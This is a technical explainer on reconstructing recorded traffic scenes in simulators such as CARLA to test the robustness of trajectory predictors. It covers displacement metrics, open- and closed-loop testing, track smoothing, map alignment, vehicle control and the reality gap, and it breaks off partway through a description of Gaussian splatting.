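# Reconstructing real traffic scenes in simulators to test the robustness of trajectory predictors

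## Trajectory prediction, robustness and reconstructed scenes

Trajectory prediction for self-driving cars means forecasting where the surrounding cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. A trajectory predictor is the model that makes the forecast. Researchers usually test predictors on recordings of real traffic by giving the model the opening of a recorded scene and measuring how far its forecast is from the paths the road users then took. In scene reconstruction, engineers rebuild the recorded scene (the roads, the road users and their motion, and sometimes the camera images) in a simulator, where they can change it and run it again. Whether a result from the reconstruction also holds on the road depends on the reconstruction's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the original scene in a stated respect such as geometry, motion or behaviour.

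### From tracked positions to possible futures

Driving software is traditionally a chain of four modules: perception, prediction, planning and control (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). Perception turns camera images and lidar (laser range) measurements into tracked objects. The predictor extends those tracks into the future. The planner chooses a path for the ego vehicle, the self-driving car whose software is under test, and control converts that path into steering and braking. Every other road user in the scene is called an agent. The planner uses the forecasts to rule out paths that could end in a collision (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025, in the survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*). Many recent systems train the modules together, partly because, according to Guan and colleagues, a separately built predictor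 may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use effectively.

A predictor typically takes in each agent's recent positions at regular intervals, often with speed and heading, and a detailed map of lanes, crossings and stop signs. Two public datasets did much to standardize this format. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in which the model receives one second of motion and must forecast the next eight, at ten positions per second. In *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), the model receives five seconds and must forecast the next six.

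These recorded tracks are cleaner than those available to a moving car. Ettinger and colleagues produced theirs with an offline labelling system that could use the whole recording, including later frames. On the road, the predictor receives tracks that the perception system produces in real time, with noise and with gaps when, for example, a cyclist passes behind a van. Abdel Madjid and colleagues list the assumption of error-free tracks among the main weaknesses of models that rely on past motion alone.

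A trajectory predictor outputs either a single future trajectory or several, each with a probability. Several are useful at a junction, for example, where a car in a lane marked for both straight on and left could plausibly do either. Until the driver signals or starts to turn, the car's track is consistent with both. Waymo's prediction challenge therefore requires six trajectories per agent, each with a likelihood, according to *MotionLM* (2023), a paper on one such predictor.

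### Scoring a forecast

The standard scores are displacement errors, which measure distance in metres between forecast and fact. Write d₁, d₂, …, d_T for the distance between the forecast position and the actual one at each of T time steps. Average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are then:

ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T

FDE = d_T

A forecast that is off by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m at three successive steps has an average displacement error (ADE) of 1.0 m and a final displacement error (FDE) of 1.5 m. When a model outputs K forecasts for the same agent, researchers usually report minADE and minFDE, the scores of the best one. If the model also outputs a second forecast that is off by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 m, then K is 2, minADE is 0.4 m and minFDE is 0.6 m.

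This rule is generous because the scorer picks the best forecast after seeing what happened, while the planner has to act beforehand. If the predictor had given the first forecast a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, minADE would still be 0.4 m, although a planner using the likelier forecast would have been off by a metre on average. Ettinger and colleagues showed that minADE keeps improving as a model outputs more forecasts, even when its confidence values are poor. Some scores penalize poor confidence values, such as Brier-minFDE, which the Argoverse 2 leaderboard uses to rank entries. It adds (1 − p)² to minFDE, where p is the probability the model gave to its best forecast. In the example, the score is 0.6 + 0.81 = 1.41.

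Miss rate counts failures instead of averaging distances. Wilson and colleagues record a miss when none of the forecasts ends within 2 m of the agent's true final position. Ettinger and colleagues use a tolerance that widens with the agent's speed and with time. They set it separately for sideways and lengthwise error, since a sideways error may mean the wrong lane, while a lengthwise error may mean only the wrong speed.

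Two further measures, off-road rate and collision rate, assess whether forecasts are plausible as traffic. Off-road rate is the share of forecasts with at least one point outside the road. Collision rate is the share of cases in which a forecast trajectory runs into another agent, but research groups define it differently. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) counts a collision when a forecast passes within 0.25 m of another agent's recorded path. Ettinger and colleagues count one when the outlines of the vehicles overlap, and they check only the most likely forecast. Collision rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. All of them are calculated from forecast paths and don't count crashes by the ego vehicle.

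### What robustness means

A robust predictor keeps its accuracy when its input changes slightly or comes from unfamiliar conditions. The fullest treatment is a survey of 17 papers by Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, which distinguishes natural from adversarial robustness. Natural robustness concerns changes that are physically possible and look like ordinary behaviour, such as a driver drifting slightly within the lane. Adversarial robustness concerns small worst-case changes, found by searching for the one that worsens the forecast most. The search needs an explicit limit on what it may alter, or it will find trajectories that no car could follow. An important limit is dynamic feasibility, which is whether a real vehicle could drive a given trajectory, judged by its acceleration and curvature. When attacks stay within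 that limit, the two kinds of robustness become similar, and Hagenus and colleagues suggest treating adversarial attacks as a way to find the most realistic of the worst cases.

The survey also divides tests by whether they alter the recordings. Three of the 17 papers leave the recordings unchanged and score the model on a selected slice of them, such as left turns, near-misses or a single city. Eleven alter the recordings, which is easy to do. *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (2023) distinguishes "complementing" alterations, which imitate situations that should occur but that nobody recorded, from "disruptive" ones such as sensor noise. Unlike slices, both kinds of alteration can produce implausible scenes, and a predictor's failure in such a scene may be weak evidence of how it would perform in real traffic.

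Which predictor performs better can depend on which part of a dataset is used for testing. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues, 2022) examines the trajectories that Waymo's challenge leaves out. The challenge scores only about 7% of the trajectories in the dataset, the ones its designers found interesting. On those, a neural network that had come third in the challenge had an average error of 1.48 m for vehicles, compared with 3.89 m for a baseline that assumes constant velocity. On the remaining trajectories, the baseline did better, with an error of 0.64 m against the network's 0.81 m. The network's developers had trained it only on the interesting trajectories. A simpler network trained on all the trajectories had an error of 0.39 m on the remaining ones, which suggests that the first network's training data contributed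 to its poor result at least as much as its method did.

Navarro and colleagues have since made slicing more systematic. They took about 45,000 Waymo scenes, held back those at one extreme of a chosen measure, and trained five models on the rest. When they held back the most safety-relevant 15%, minFDE was on average 11% higher on unfamiliar scenes than on familiar ones. When they held back unusual road layouts, it was 13% higher. With a random split, the difference was under 1%. In a third test, they combined slicing with alteration by deleting irrelevant agents from the most crowded scenes, and the error rose by 21%.

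Percentages like these can make a bad model look robust, because it has little accuracy to lose. On the safety-relevant scenes, the weakest predictor in the comparison, which used neither the map nor the other agents, got only 3% worse, while the much stronger Wayformer got 11% worse. Yet their final errors were 11.3 m and 2.4 m, respectively. Navarro and colleagues therefore report two scores, "quality" for accuracy relative to a simple baseline and "stability" for accuracy relative to the same model without the shift. The two scores rank the models in nearly opposite orders.

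The choice of metric also matters. On those same safety-relevant scenes, the average collision rate rose by 26%, more than twice the rise in minFDE. Of the papers Hagenus and colleagues surveyed, 16 reported ADE and only two reported collision rate. They note that a large ADE does not by itself imply a crash or any other concrete consequence.

### What a recording cannot supply

Ettinger and colleagues observe that vehicles usually go straight at constant velocity. To build their datasets, both they and Wilson and colleagues searched much larger archives for merges, unprotected turns and other difficult situations. Searching helps, but it can only find what the cars happened to record. Dangerous events are so rare that collecting enough of them takes an enormous amount of extra driving, a problem Hagenus and colleagues refer to as the "Curse of Rarity".

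Each recorded scene also shows only one outcome. If the car at the junction turned left, a predictor that gave most weight to going straight looks wrong, even if half the drivers in that position would have gone straight. Allowing the predictor six forecasts reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it, because the recording still contains no evidence of how likely the other outcomes were.

In a recording, the ego vehicle's motion is fixed, so a forecast cannot affect it. On a real road, the forecast affects how the ego vehicle drives, and other drivers react to that. Researchers call this difference the dynamics gap.

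A reconstructed scene partly fills these gaps. Once engineers have converted the map and the tracks into a form the simulator can run, they can repeat the scene with only one change, such as a pedestrian stepping out half a second earlier. If the forecast fails only in the changed run, the earlier step is the cause. Two separate recordings rarely allow that inference because they differ in road, speed, visibility and much else. *CriticalScenes* (2026) cites NeuroNCAP, a benchmark that makes controlled changes of this kind in rebuilt scenes to expose unsafe behaviour in camera-based planners. Engineers can also test rare events that were never recorded, provided that somebody can build believable versions of them from ordinary ones.

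### Open and closed loop, replayed and reactive traffic

Suppose a car comes down a motorway ramp just ahead of the ego vehicle, and a third car follows the ego vehicle at a normal distance. In the recording, the ego vehicle slowed and the ramp car merged ahead of it.

In an open-loop test, the model's output is scored but has no effect on what happens next. For example, the predictor might receive the opening of the scene and forecast that the ramp car will slow down and merge behind. The test logs an error of several metres, but the ego vehicle still slows down because it did so in the recording.

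In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle acts on the predictor's output. If the predictor forecasts that the ramp car will drop back, the planner holds its speed. Half a second later, the ego vehicle is further along than it was in the recording, the gap has narrowed, and the predictor receives an input that its own earlier forecast helped to create. The next forecast may or may not correct the mistake in time for the planner to brake, and the open-loop error does not show which will happen. Small deviations can also accumulate. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) proposes this "snowball effect" as one reason why the two kinds of test disagree, since a deviation too slight to matter in a four-second test can make the car miss a green light on a route of several minutes.

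Researchers use the two terms inconsistently. That paper treats NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans against recorded traffic, as open-loop, whereas *nuPlan-R* (2025) lists it among closed-loop benchmarks with non-reactive agents. It helps to check whether the model ever receives an input that its own output has changed.

In closed-loop testing, unlike open-loop testing, the simulator must determine what the other agents do once the ego vehicle departs from the recording. Under log replay, they repeat their recorded motion regardless. The ramp car moves over at its recorded time and hits the side of the ego vehicle, which is now in the way. The bad forecast is partly to blame, but a human driver would probably have looked and waited. The third car is a clearer case. If the ego vehicle brakes harder than it did in the recording, the replayed car behind doesn't react and hits it.

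Reactive agents respond to the ego vehicle and to one another. The following car brakes, and the ramp car might wait or speed up, depending on the rules or learned model that drives it. Among reactive agents, *nuPlan-R* distinguishes those that follow a hand-written car-following formula from those driven by a model learned from data, and it uses the learned kind on the grounds that they are more varied and human-like.

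An experiment by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, shows how much this choice matters. They ran four planners through 656 episodes in rebuilt scenes, first with log replay and then with reactive traffic. Their reactive cars follow the recorded path and speed until something blocks them, then brake, and later return to their recorded schedule. Under replay, 195 episodes contained a collision that was not the planner's fault, nearly always because a replayed car had driven into the back of the ego vehicle. With reactive traffic, only 9 did. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, but the change was not statistically significant. The planners ranked in the same order both times, although the differences between adjacent planners were too small to separate them. The planners worked directly from camera and lidar data, so the experiment is evidence about the test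 method and not about any stand-alone predictor.

Log replay is still defensible as a test. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes a predictor trained among reactive agents but tested under log replay, on the grounds that replay is reproducible and keeps simulated drivers' mistakes from affecting the ego vehicle's score. This argument weakens as the ego vehicle drifts from its recorded path and rear-end collisions start to occur.

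With reactive traffic, the result depends on how the traffic model was written. When Li and colleagues replaced their traffic with a few simple car-following vehicles, about half the episodes switched between collision and no collision, compared with 5 to 6% when they repeated runs with nothing changed. The replacement altered the density of the traffic as well as its behaviour, so the figure is an upper bound on the effect of behaviour alone. They did not test whether their own reactive cars drive the way people do.

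## How a recorded scene is rebuilt in a simulator

Engineers rebuild a recorded scene in seven steps. They choose a recording, extract and smooth the vehicle tracks, build a map of the roads, align the tracks with the map, place a simulated vehicle at the start of each track, set it moving, and compare the result with the recording. Most of the systems described here use CARLA, an open-source simulator that is built on a video-game engine and models vehicle physics, cameras and lidar. Any of these steps can alter what a trajectory predictor receives, so the rebuilding itself may cause a forecast to fail in the rebuilt scene.

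### Choosing a source

Video from above gives the cleanest tracks because cars seldom block one another from view. *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios* (Osiński, Miłoś and colleagues, 2020), an early large-scale reconstruction, used video of two American highways from the NGSIM dataset and drone footage of seven German roundabouts from the openDD dataset. It extracted more than 60,000 short scenes of cars changing lanes or crossing a roundabout. *RounD-KITTI* (Nadar and Härri), a reconstruction made at the French research school EURECOM, reports an average position error below 10 cm for RounD, a drone dataset similar to openDD. But a drone records only one place, and it collects no camera or lidar data from the driver's position.

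Sensors on a car cover far more road, but they miss whatever is blocked from view. For *DrivIng*, Rößle, Xie and colleagues (2026) drove an 18 km route by day, at dusk and at night, and built a copy of the whole route in CARLA with more than 10,000 traffic signs. About 60% of the objects they labelled were within 50 m of the car, so the reconstructed traffic thins out with distance even where the real road was busy.

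Dashcam videos show crashes, which research cars rarely record. *Traffic Accident Reconstruction Using Monocular Dashcam Videos* (Chandratre, 2022) describes DeepCrashTest-V2, a toolbox that turns these videos into CARLA scenes. It uses footage from a single camera to estimate the camera's focal length, then the motion of the car carrying the camera, then the position of every other vehicle relative to that car. Errors in one step carry into the next, so if the estimate of the car's own motion is off by a metre, the positions of all the other vehicles are off by a metre too.

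A crash report usually contains no tracks. *TRACE* (2026) combines accident reports with road-network data to produce CARLA scenes, and *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes software that converts police reports into programs that describe scenes. Two assessors compared the scenes from the police-report software with the original police sketches and summaries. For two of the road layouts, more than 80% of their ratings were "Match", the highest of four grades. These ratings are good evidence that the right vehicles met in the right way, but not of where each vehicle was at each tenth of a second. The software has to make up those positions, and a predictor depends on them.

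### Turning positions into driving commands

A track is a list of positions, whereas a driver controls a car by accelerating and steering. Engineers convert one into the other to check a track's dynamic feasibility, or to make a simulated car drive it. Write Δt for the time step, v and v′ for the speeds at two successive steps, and θ and θ′ for the headings in radians. Then:

acceleration a = (v′ − v) / Δt

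curvature κ = (θ′ − θ) / (v Δt)

Curvature is the change in heading per metre travelled, and its inverse is the turning radius. If a car moving at 10 m/s turns by 0.02 radians in 0.1 s, its path has a curvature of 0.02 per metre and a turning radius of 50 m.

*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino et al., 2023), the paper on Waymo's research simulator, uses these formulas, but the distance in the second one also includes the effect of acceleration during the step. It counts a movement as infeasible if the acceleration exceeds 6 m/s² or the curvature exceeds 0.3 per metre (a radius of about 3.3 m). It sets both limits just above the highest values in the recorded driving of Waymo's own cars.

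Calculating accelerations from recorded positions greatly magnifies small errors. A car travelling at a steady 10 m/s and recorded ten times a second should appear at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 m along the road. If the tracking software puts the third position at 2.1 m, the speeds between successive positions come out as 10, 11, 9 and 10 m/s, and the accelerations as +10, −20 and +10 m/s², even though the car never changed speed. In general, a single position error e produces a false acceleration of −2e/Δt² at that step and +e/Δt² at the steps on either side, where Δt is the time between recordings.

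No ordinary car brakes at 20 m/s². *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025) used such limits to check its own tracks, with a normal acceleration range of −8 to +5 m/s² and a limit of 15 m/s³ in either direction on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. In the example, jerk reaches 300 m/s³.

Recording more often makes the problem worse, because the acceleration calculation divides by the square of the time step. At RounD's 25 frames per second, the same 10 cm error produces a false acceleration of −125 m/s². Real tracks are rarely that bad, since errors in neighbouring frames tend to be similar, and a constant 10 cm offset produces no false acceleration.

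Sideways errors distort curvature instead. At 10 m/s, one position recorded 0.1 m too far to the side makes the car appear to head about 0.1 radians to one side and then 0.1 radians to the other, which gives a false curvature of 0.2 per metre. This is within the Waymax curvature limit, although a car turning that tightly at 10 m/s would need a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can provide. At 2 m/s the car covers only 0.2 m per step, so the same error gives a false curvature of more than 4 per metre, and a slow car in noisy data can seem to spin on the spot.

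How much a 10 cm position error harms a forecast depends on the predictor's inputs. A predictor that uses only positions receives a path with a 10 cm kink, while one that also uses speed receives a false jump of 1 m/s as well. If the error is in the last position before the forecast, a constant-velocity model will place the car about 8 m too far ahead after eight seconds.

### Smoothing, and what it erases

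Raw tracks can be very noisy. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) gives an example where the data imply that a driver switched between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. Engineers therefore smooth tracks before converting them, by replacing each position with an average of its neighbours or by fitting a smooth curve through the points.

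Even light smoothing removes most of the false acceleration in the example above. Averaging each position with the ones before and after it reduces the largest false acceleration from 20 to 3.3 m/s². Osiński and colleagues smoothed their highway tracks over a 1.5 s window. A plain average of that length would reduce the example's largest false acceleration to 0.7 m/s².

The same average also flattens real events. Suppose a driver brakes at 8 m/s² for half a second. Averaging over 1.5 s spreads the braking over two seconds and lowers its peak to 2.7 m/s². The smoothed braking also begins 0.75 s before the real braking, because the average at each moment includes later positions. If engineers smooth a whole track before dividing it into the predictor's input and the future to be forecast, some of that future leaks into the input. The forecast will then look better than it would on the road,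 where later positions aren't available.

The choice of method for removing noise from recorded tracks depends on assumptions about that noise. *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025) reports noise and outliers in Waymo's tracks and compares three methods for removing them. Spline smoothing fits a flexible curve and suits gradual motion with little noise. Kalman filtering combines each measurement with a prediction from a motion model. It usually assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which may not be true of Waymo's tracks. The paper uses the third method, a wavelet transform, which separates quick fluctuations from slower ones. None of these methods can distinguish a sudden slowdown caused by a tracking error from real braking using the positions alone.

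Some evidence suggests that Waymo's tracks are already too smooth. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared the Waymo data with its own helicopter footage of driverless taxis in Phoenix. Abrupt braking and short gaps between vehicles were underrepresented in the Waymo data. In five of the 38 cases where a taxi slowed to a stop behind another car, it followed a pattern that was very improbable given the Waymo recordings. When human drivers left a traffic light, the second car in the queue followed the first after an average of 2.89 s in the Waymo data, compared with 2.31 s in an older study filmed by traffic cameras.

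A robustness test built only from Waymo's recorded tracks probably contains too few sudden stops. Zhang and colleagues suspect that smoothing in Waymo's offline labelling is the cause, but their comparison cannot isolate it because the recordings date from before 2021 and come from several cities, and the taxis' software has changed since.

### Building the map and lining up the tracks

CARLA needs a map in OpenDRIVE, a format made for driving simulators. According to *Bridging Simulation and Usability* (2025), an OpenDRIVE map describes road geometry to the centimetre, including curvature and slope, and contains lane connections and traffic lights. Few recordings come with such a map, so engineers often start from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain.

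OpenStreetMap is rarely precise enough by itself. Nadar, Lafon and Härri abandoned it in an earlier EURECOM reconstruction, *A RounD-like Roundabout Scenario in CARLA Simulator*, and worked out the roundabout's dimensions from the vehicles' paths. For RounD-KITTI, Nadar and Härri started from OpenStreetMap, then corrected the lane widths and the curves of the entries and exits by hand in a road-design program. Osiński and colleagues built all nine of their maps manually.

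DeepCrashTest-V2 avoids the manual work by assuming that every lane is 4 m wide. Suppose the real lanes are 3.5 m wide and the map and tracks line up at the edge of the road. A car in the middle of the third lane is then 8.75 m from the edge. On the simulated road, the third lane starts at 8 m, so a car 1.8 m wide overlaps the lane line. A predictor that uses the map could reasonably forecast a lane change that the real car did not make.

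Many research datasets use another format, Lanelet2, or the closely related one of CommonRoad, a collection of test scenes for planners. Both divide the road into short segments, each with a left and a right boundary defined by a series of points. OpenDRIVE instead builds a reference line from straight lines, arcs and clothoids (curves that tighten at a constant rate) and places the lanes beside it. *CommonRoad-CARLA Interface* (Maierhofer and Althoff, 2024) describes a converter that turns the segments into OpenDRIVE roads. It starts from one segment and gathers the neighbouring ones that belong to the same road. It then fits lines and curves to the boundary between the two driving directions, which becomes the reference line, and calculates the width of each lane. The paper shows pictures of three converted maps but doesn't measure how far the lane edges moved.

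The tracks and the map must also share one coordinate system. A one-degree rotation error shifts a car 1.7 m, half the width of a lane, if the car is 100 m from the centre of rotation. CARLA's sideways axis points the opposite way from that of most datasets, so the traffic is mirrored unless the axis is flipped. Datasets also differ in which point on the vehicle a position refers to, and Osiński and colleagues had to convert NGSIM's convention to CARLA's. Mistaking the front bumper for the centre misplaces a 4.5 m car by 2.25 m. The simulation and the recording must also use the same time step. Nadar and Härri ran CARLA at RounD's 25 steps per second, while Osiński and colleagues reduced openDD's 30 frames per second to 10.

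### Placing the agents

The next step is to assign each track a vehicle model from CARLA's limited stock, usually the one closest in size to the recorded vehicle. Chandratre had 21 models to choose from. A poor match can cause crashes in the simulation that did not happen in the recording. When Nadar and colleagues first put RounD traffic into CARLA, cars overlapped where the streams of traffic met because the simulated cars differed in size from the real ones.

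Recorded agents also disappear and reappear when the sensors temporarily fail to detect them. Reconstructions usually either fill the gap with guessed positions or leave the agent out while it is hidden. DeepCrashTest-V2 removes vehicles that repeatedly flicker in and out of view or are visible for less than one or two seconds. Chandratre notes that a flickering vehicle may be part of the crash, so users can switch this filter off.

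A vehicle in CARLA starts at rest, but RounD's vehicles enter the recording at 13 to 56 km/h. Nadar and Härri therefore gave each simulated car a run-up. They measured how long and how far the car takes to reach each speed, then started it that much earlier and further back. It needs about 19 seconds and 222 m to reach 57 km/h. The car has the right speed by the first recorded frame, but a predictor that uses the preceding five seconds as input would receive the run-up instead of recorded driving. The test should therefore begin only once the predictor's whole input window lies inside the recording.

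### Forcing a vehicle along its track or steering it

Most simulators have a physics engine, which calculates how a vehicle with a given mass, engine and tyres responds to the controls. Placing a vehicle directly at its recorded positions bypasses this calculation. OpenSCENARIO, a standard file format for driving scenes from the industry body ASAM, has two modes for moving a vehicle along a recorded track. In "position" mode, according to ASAM's *6.9 Trajectories*, the vehicle follows the track exactly, and if it is not on the track when the motion begins, it teleports there. In "follow" mode, a controller steers the vehicle as close to the track as its physical limits allow. The path may then differ from one simulator to another, according to ASAM's *Class TrajectoryFollowingMode*.

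Forcing vehicles to follow their recorded trajectories is simple and accurate. Osiński and colleagues reset the position and speed of each replayed vehicle every 100 ms. In DrivIng's exact replay mode, a script clears the scene at every frame and puts each agent back at its recorded position, so the physics engine does not affect their motion.

The predictor then receives the original track, including any noise left after smoothing. A forced vehicle can jump sideways or, as *EasyChauffeur* (2024) points out about the equivalent setting in Waymax, spin in place. After a collision it carries on, because the next reset puts it back on its track. The published replay procedure for DrivIng sets only position and orientation, so speeds that a predictor reads directly from the simulator may be wrong. It's safer to calculate speed from the positions.

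Steering the simulated car produces motion that a real car could perform, but the car drifts away from the recording. Replaying the calculated accelerations lets errors build up, and a constant error of 0.2 m/s² puts a car 2.5 m out after five seconds. *Imagining The Road Ahead* (2021) describes how to prevent this buildup by calculating each command from the car's current simulated position to the next recorded one. Its simplified car model, which treats the vehicle as a bicycle with one front and one rear wheel, still fits recorded tracks "closely but not exactly".

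When Nadar and colleagues gave CARLA the positions and speeds from RounD as targets, the simulated cars drifted from the recording. CARLA's standard controller adjusts the throttle according to the difference between the actual and target speeds, and it needs several steps to reach each target. Because the targets came in quick succession, the cars' speeds became jagged and their timing relative to one another changed. Some cars came closer to colliding than they had in the recording. As an alternative, the team kept only each car's entry, exit and average speed and let CARLA determine the rest of its motion, which produces similar traffic but doesn't reproduce the recorded scene.

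In RounD-KITTI, Nadar and Härri improved the steering. Some tracks had made cars turn sharply left and hit the kerb, apparently because of small position errors, so they wrote software to find abrupt steering changes and replace the faulty points. They also used a speed controller that plans several steps ahead, and a steering rule known as the Stanley control law:

δ = Δψ + arctan(Kₑ e / (Kᵥ + v))

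Here δ is the steering angle, Δψ is the difference between the car's heading and the track's direction, e is the car's sideways distance from the track, and v is the car's speed. The engineer tunes the constants Kₑ and Kᵥ. The first term turns the car parallel to the track, and the second steers it back towards the track, more gently at higher speed.

When a controller steers the simulated cars, the predictor receives smooth, drivable tracks that differ from the recorded ones. Timing is the main concern. A car that runs half a second late at 10 m/s is 5 m behind its recorded position, which can make a gap large enough for merging when the recorded gap was too small. If the forecast begins from the simulated position, engineers should compare it with where the simulated car went next, or they will count the controller's drift as the predictor's error.

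Several toolkits support both methods. The interface by Maierhofer and Althoff has seven ways to control a vehicle, from directly setting its position to steering it with a physical wheel. *Cam2Sim* (2026) offers both exact replay and closed-loop driving, with images from neural rendering. Waymax's reactive agents use a compromise in which they follow the recorded path while a car-following rule sets their speed. The predictor's input therefore starts as recorded human driving and is gradually replaced by motion generated with the rule.

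Osiński and colleagues considered reactive traffic but chose replay. They argued that with replay the ego vehicle can always complete the manoeuvre, because a human driver completed it in the same traffic. For reactive traffic, hand-written rules would not cover the variety of real drivers, and nobody knows how a learned model will respond to behaviour absent from its training data. They also worried that if other vehicles always yielded, the best way to change lanes would be to move over immediately without looking.

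### What the systems keep and leave out

CARLA's own traffic manager is poorly suited to recreating collisions and near-misses because it is designed to avoid them. Given a start and a destination, it finds a collision-free path. In *Reproduction of Real-World Scenarios in CARLA*, Ai, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) changed CARLA's source code so that vehicles follow their exact recorded paths, even into a crash. Scripts that set positions directly, such as those of Osiński and colleagues, already bypassed the traffic manager in 2020, so the main contribution of the 2025 work is to build exact replay into the simulator.

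Every dataset has its own format. *ScenarioNet* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) converts scenes from Waymo, nuPlan, nuScenes, Lyft and Argoverse into one common structure with four parts: map features, objects, traffic lights and general information such as the time step. The MetaDrive simulator then runs the scenes, with vehicles that either replay their recorded tracks or follow them but slow down for whatever is in front. Researchers can test one predictor on several datasets without rewriting the software each time.

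ScenarioNet's common format keeps positions and speeds but not the original camera and lidar data, and its rendered images depend on vehicle models found on the internet. When the recording has no valid data for an object, MetaDrive deletes it. A car hidden behind a lorry for two seconds therefore disappears from the simulation for that time, and the ego vehicle could drive through the space it should occupy. For their own experiments, Li, Peng and colleagues also removed scenes in which the ego vehicle moved less than 10 m. This would exclude a long wait to turn across traffic, where forecasts matter a great deal.

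| System | Source | What it rebuilds | What it leaves out or assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios (Osiński and colleagues) | Highway and drone video | Nine sites, with replayed traffic around a physically simulated ego vehicle | Any reaction by other drivers |
| First RounD reconstruction (Nadar and colleagues) | Drone video | One roundabout and its private cars | Lorries, cyclists and pedestrians; true vehicle sizes |
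| RounD-KITTI (Nadar and Härri) | Drone video | A roundabout with steered cars and simulated camera and lidar | Differences in how vehicles handle, since the controller is tuned to one car model |
| CommonRoad-CARLA interface (Maierhofer and Althoff) | CommonRoad scenes and public datasets | Roads, signs, traffic lights and agents | Buildings and scenery around converted maps |
| 2025 CARLA extension (Ai and colleagues) | Collisions and near-collisions | Exact vehicle paths | Evasive action by the replayed vehicles |
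| DeepCrashTest-V2 (Chandratre) | Dashcam video | Roads, buildings, traffic, weather and car colours | Real lane widths; camera tilt; driving off the road |
| ScenarioNet (Li, Peng and colleagues) | Five public datasets | Lanes, traffic lights and tracks in one format | Original sensor data; objects while they are hidden |

### Checking the copy against the recording

The simplest check is the average displacement error (ADE) between each simulated vehicle's path and its recorded one, which Fu and colleagues include in Waymax. Here ADE measures how closely the replay matches the recording, so a low value is not evidence about the predictor. Gaps between vehicles and the number of collisions are worth checking separately, because two simulated cars can each be only half a metre out of position and still touch when the real ones did not.

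Published checks of reconstruction accuracy are often limited. Nadar and Härri show that one randomly chosen car stayed close to its recorded speed, and report that none of the 256 vehicles collided while following their recorded tracks. Chandratre compared the estimated speed of the camera car with its true speed in eight recordings from KITTI, a research dataset, and found typical errors of at most 0.44 m/s. Crash videos from the internet have no true values to compare with, so Chandratre judged those scenes by eye. He argued that engineers don't need an exact copy because they will modify the scenes anyway. That is reasonable for testing a whole car against a plausible crash, but much less so for testing a predictor, whose errors are often no larger than those of the reconstruction.

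A more direct check is to run the predictor on both the original tracks and the rebuilt scene before changing the scene. Any difference between the two forecasts comes from the reconstruction. If the forecast moves by a metre at this stage, a further one-metre shift in a later experiment is weak evidence about the predictor's robustness.

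## Comparisons of rebuilt scenes with the real road

A rebuilt scene can match its recording closely and still differ from the real road, because the recording leaves things out. So researchers also run the same software on a real road and in a simulated copy of it, and call the difference in results the reality gap. Because of this gap, software may pass in simulation and then fail on the road, or fail in simulation only because the copy is flawed.

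*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the reality gap. Of these, 40 tested camera perception, 37 tested a complete driving system, and only two tested a trajectory predictor. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other kinds of software, and how far it applies to a predictor depends on the predictor's inputs.

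### The layers of fidelity

Many predictors use only tracked boxes (the position, size and heading of each agent) and a map, so only some mismatches between the rebuilt scene and the real road affect their input.

| Layer | Example of a mismatch | Route to a predictor that reads boxes and a map |
|---|---|---|
| Road geometry | A lane 4 m wide that is really 3.5 m | The map |
| Vehicle motion | A car that brakes too gently | The tracks |
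| Behaviour of other agents | A driver who never gives way | The tracks |
| Sensor data | Flat lighting, or missing lidar points | None, unless perception software produces the tracks |
| Tracking errors | A cyclist whom the tracker never loses behind a van | The tracks, if the test includes a tracker |
| Timing | Tracks that arrive without delay | The age of the latest positions |

Sensor data is the layer that a comparison can sometimes leave out. If the simulator passes its own stored positions to the predictor, the lighting, paint and road texture have no effect on the forecast. They directly affect only models that read camera images, just as missing lidar points affect models that read lidar. The survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes some predictors as "perception-based" because they predict trajectories from raw sensor data without a separate tracking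 step.

Timing errors are easy to overlook. A car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m in a tenth of a second, so if its latest tracked position is that old, the forecast starts 1.5 m too far back. A simulator that pauses while the software computes hides this delay. An error of half a metre in the ego vehicle's estimate of its own position also shifts every tracked agent by half a metre relative to the lanes. Only seven of the 235 studies in the review looked at that estimate.

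### How Gaussian splatting works

CARLA draws its images from hand-made 3D models, and the images look like a video game. Neural rendering learns a scene's appearance from recorded images, so that new images resemble the recording. 3D Gaussian splatting, a fast form of neural rendering, represents the scene as a very large number of soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids. Each ellipsoid has 14 numbers: three for position, three for size, four for orientation, one for opacity and three for colour (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction*).

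To draw a pixel, the software projects the ellipsoids onto the image, sorts those that cover the pixel from nearest to farthest, and blends their colours. The weight of the i-th ellipsoid is:

wᵢ = αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

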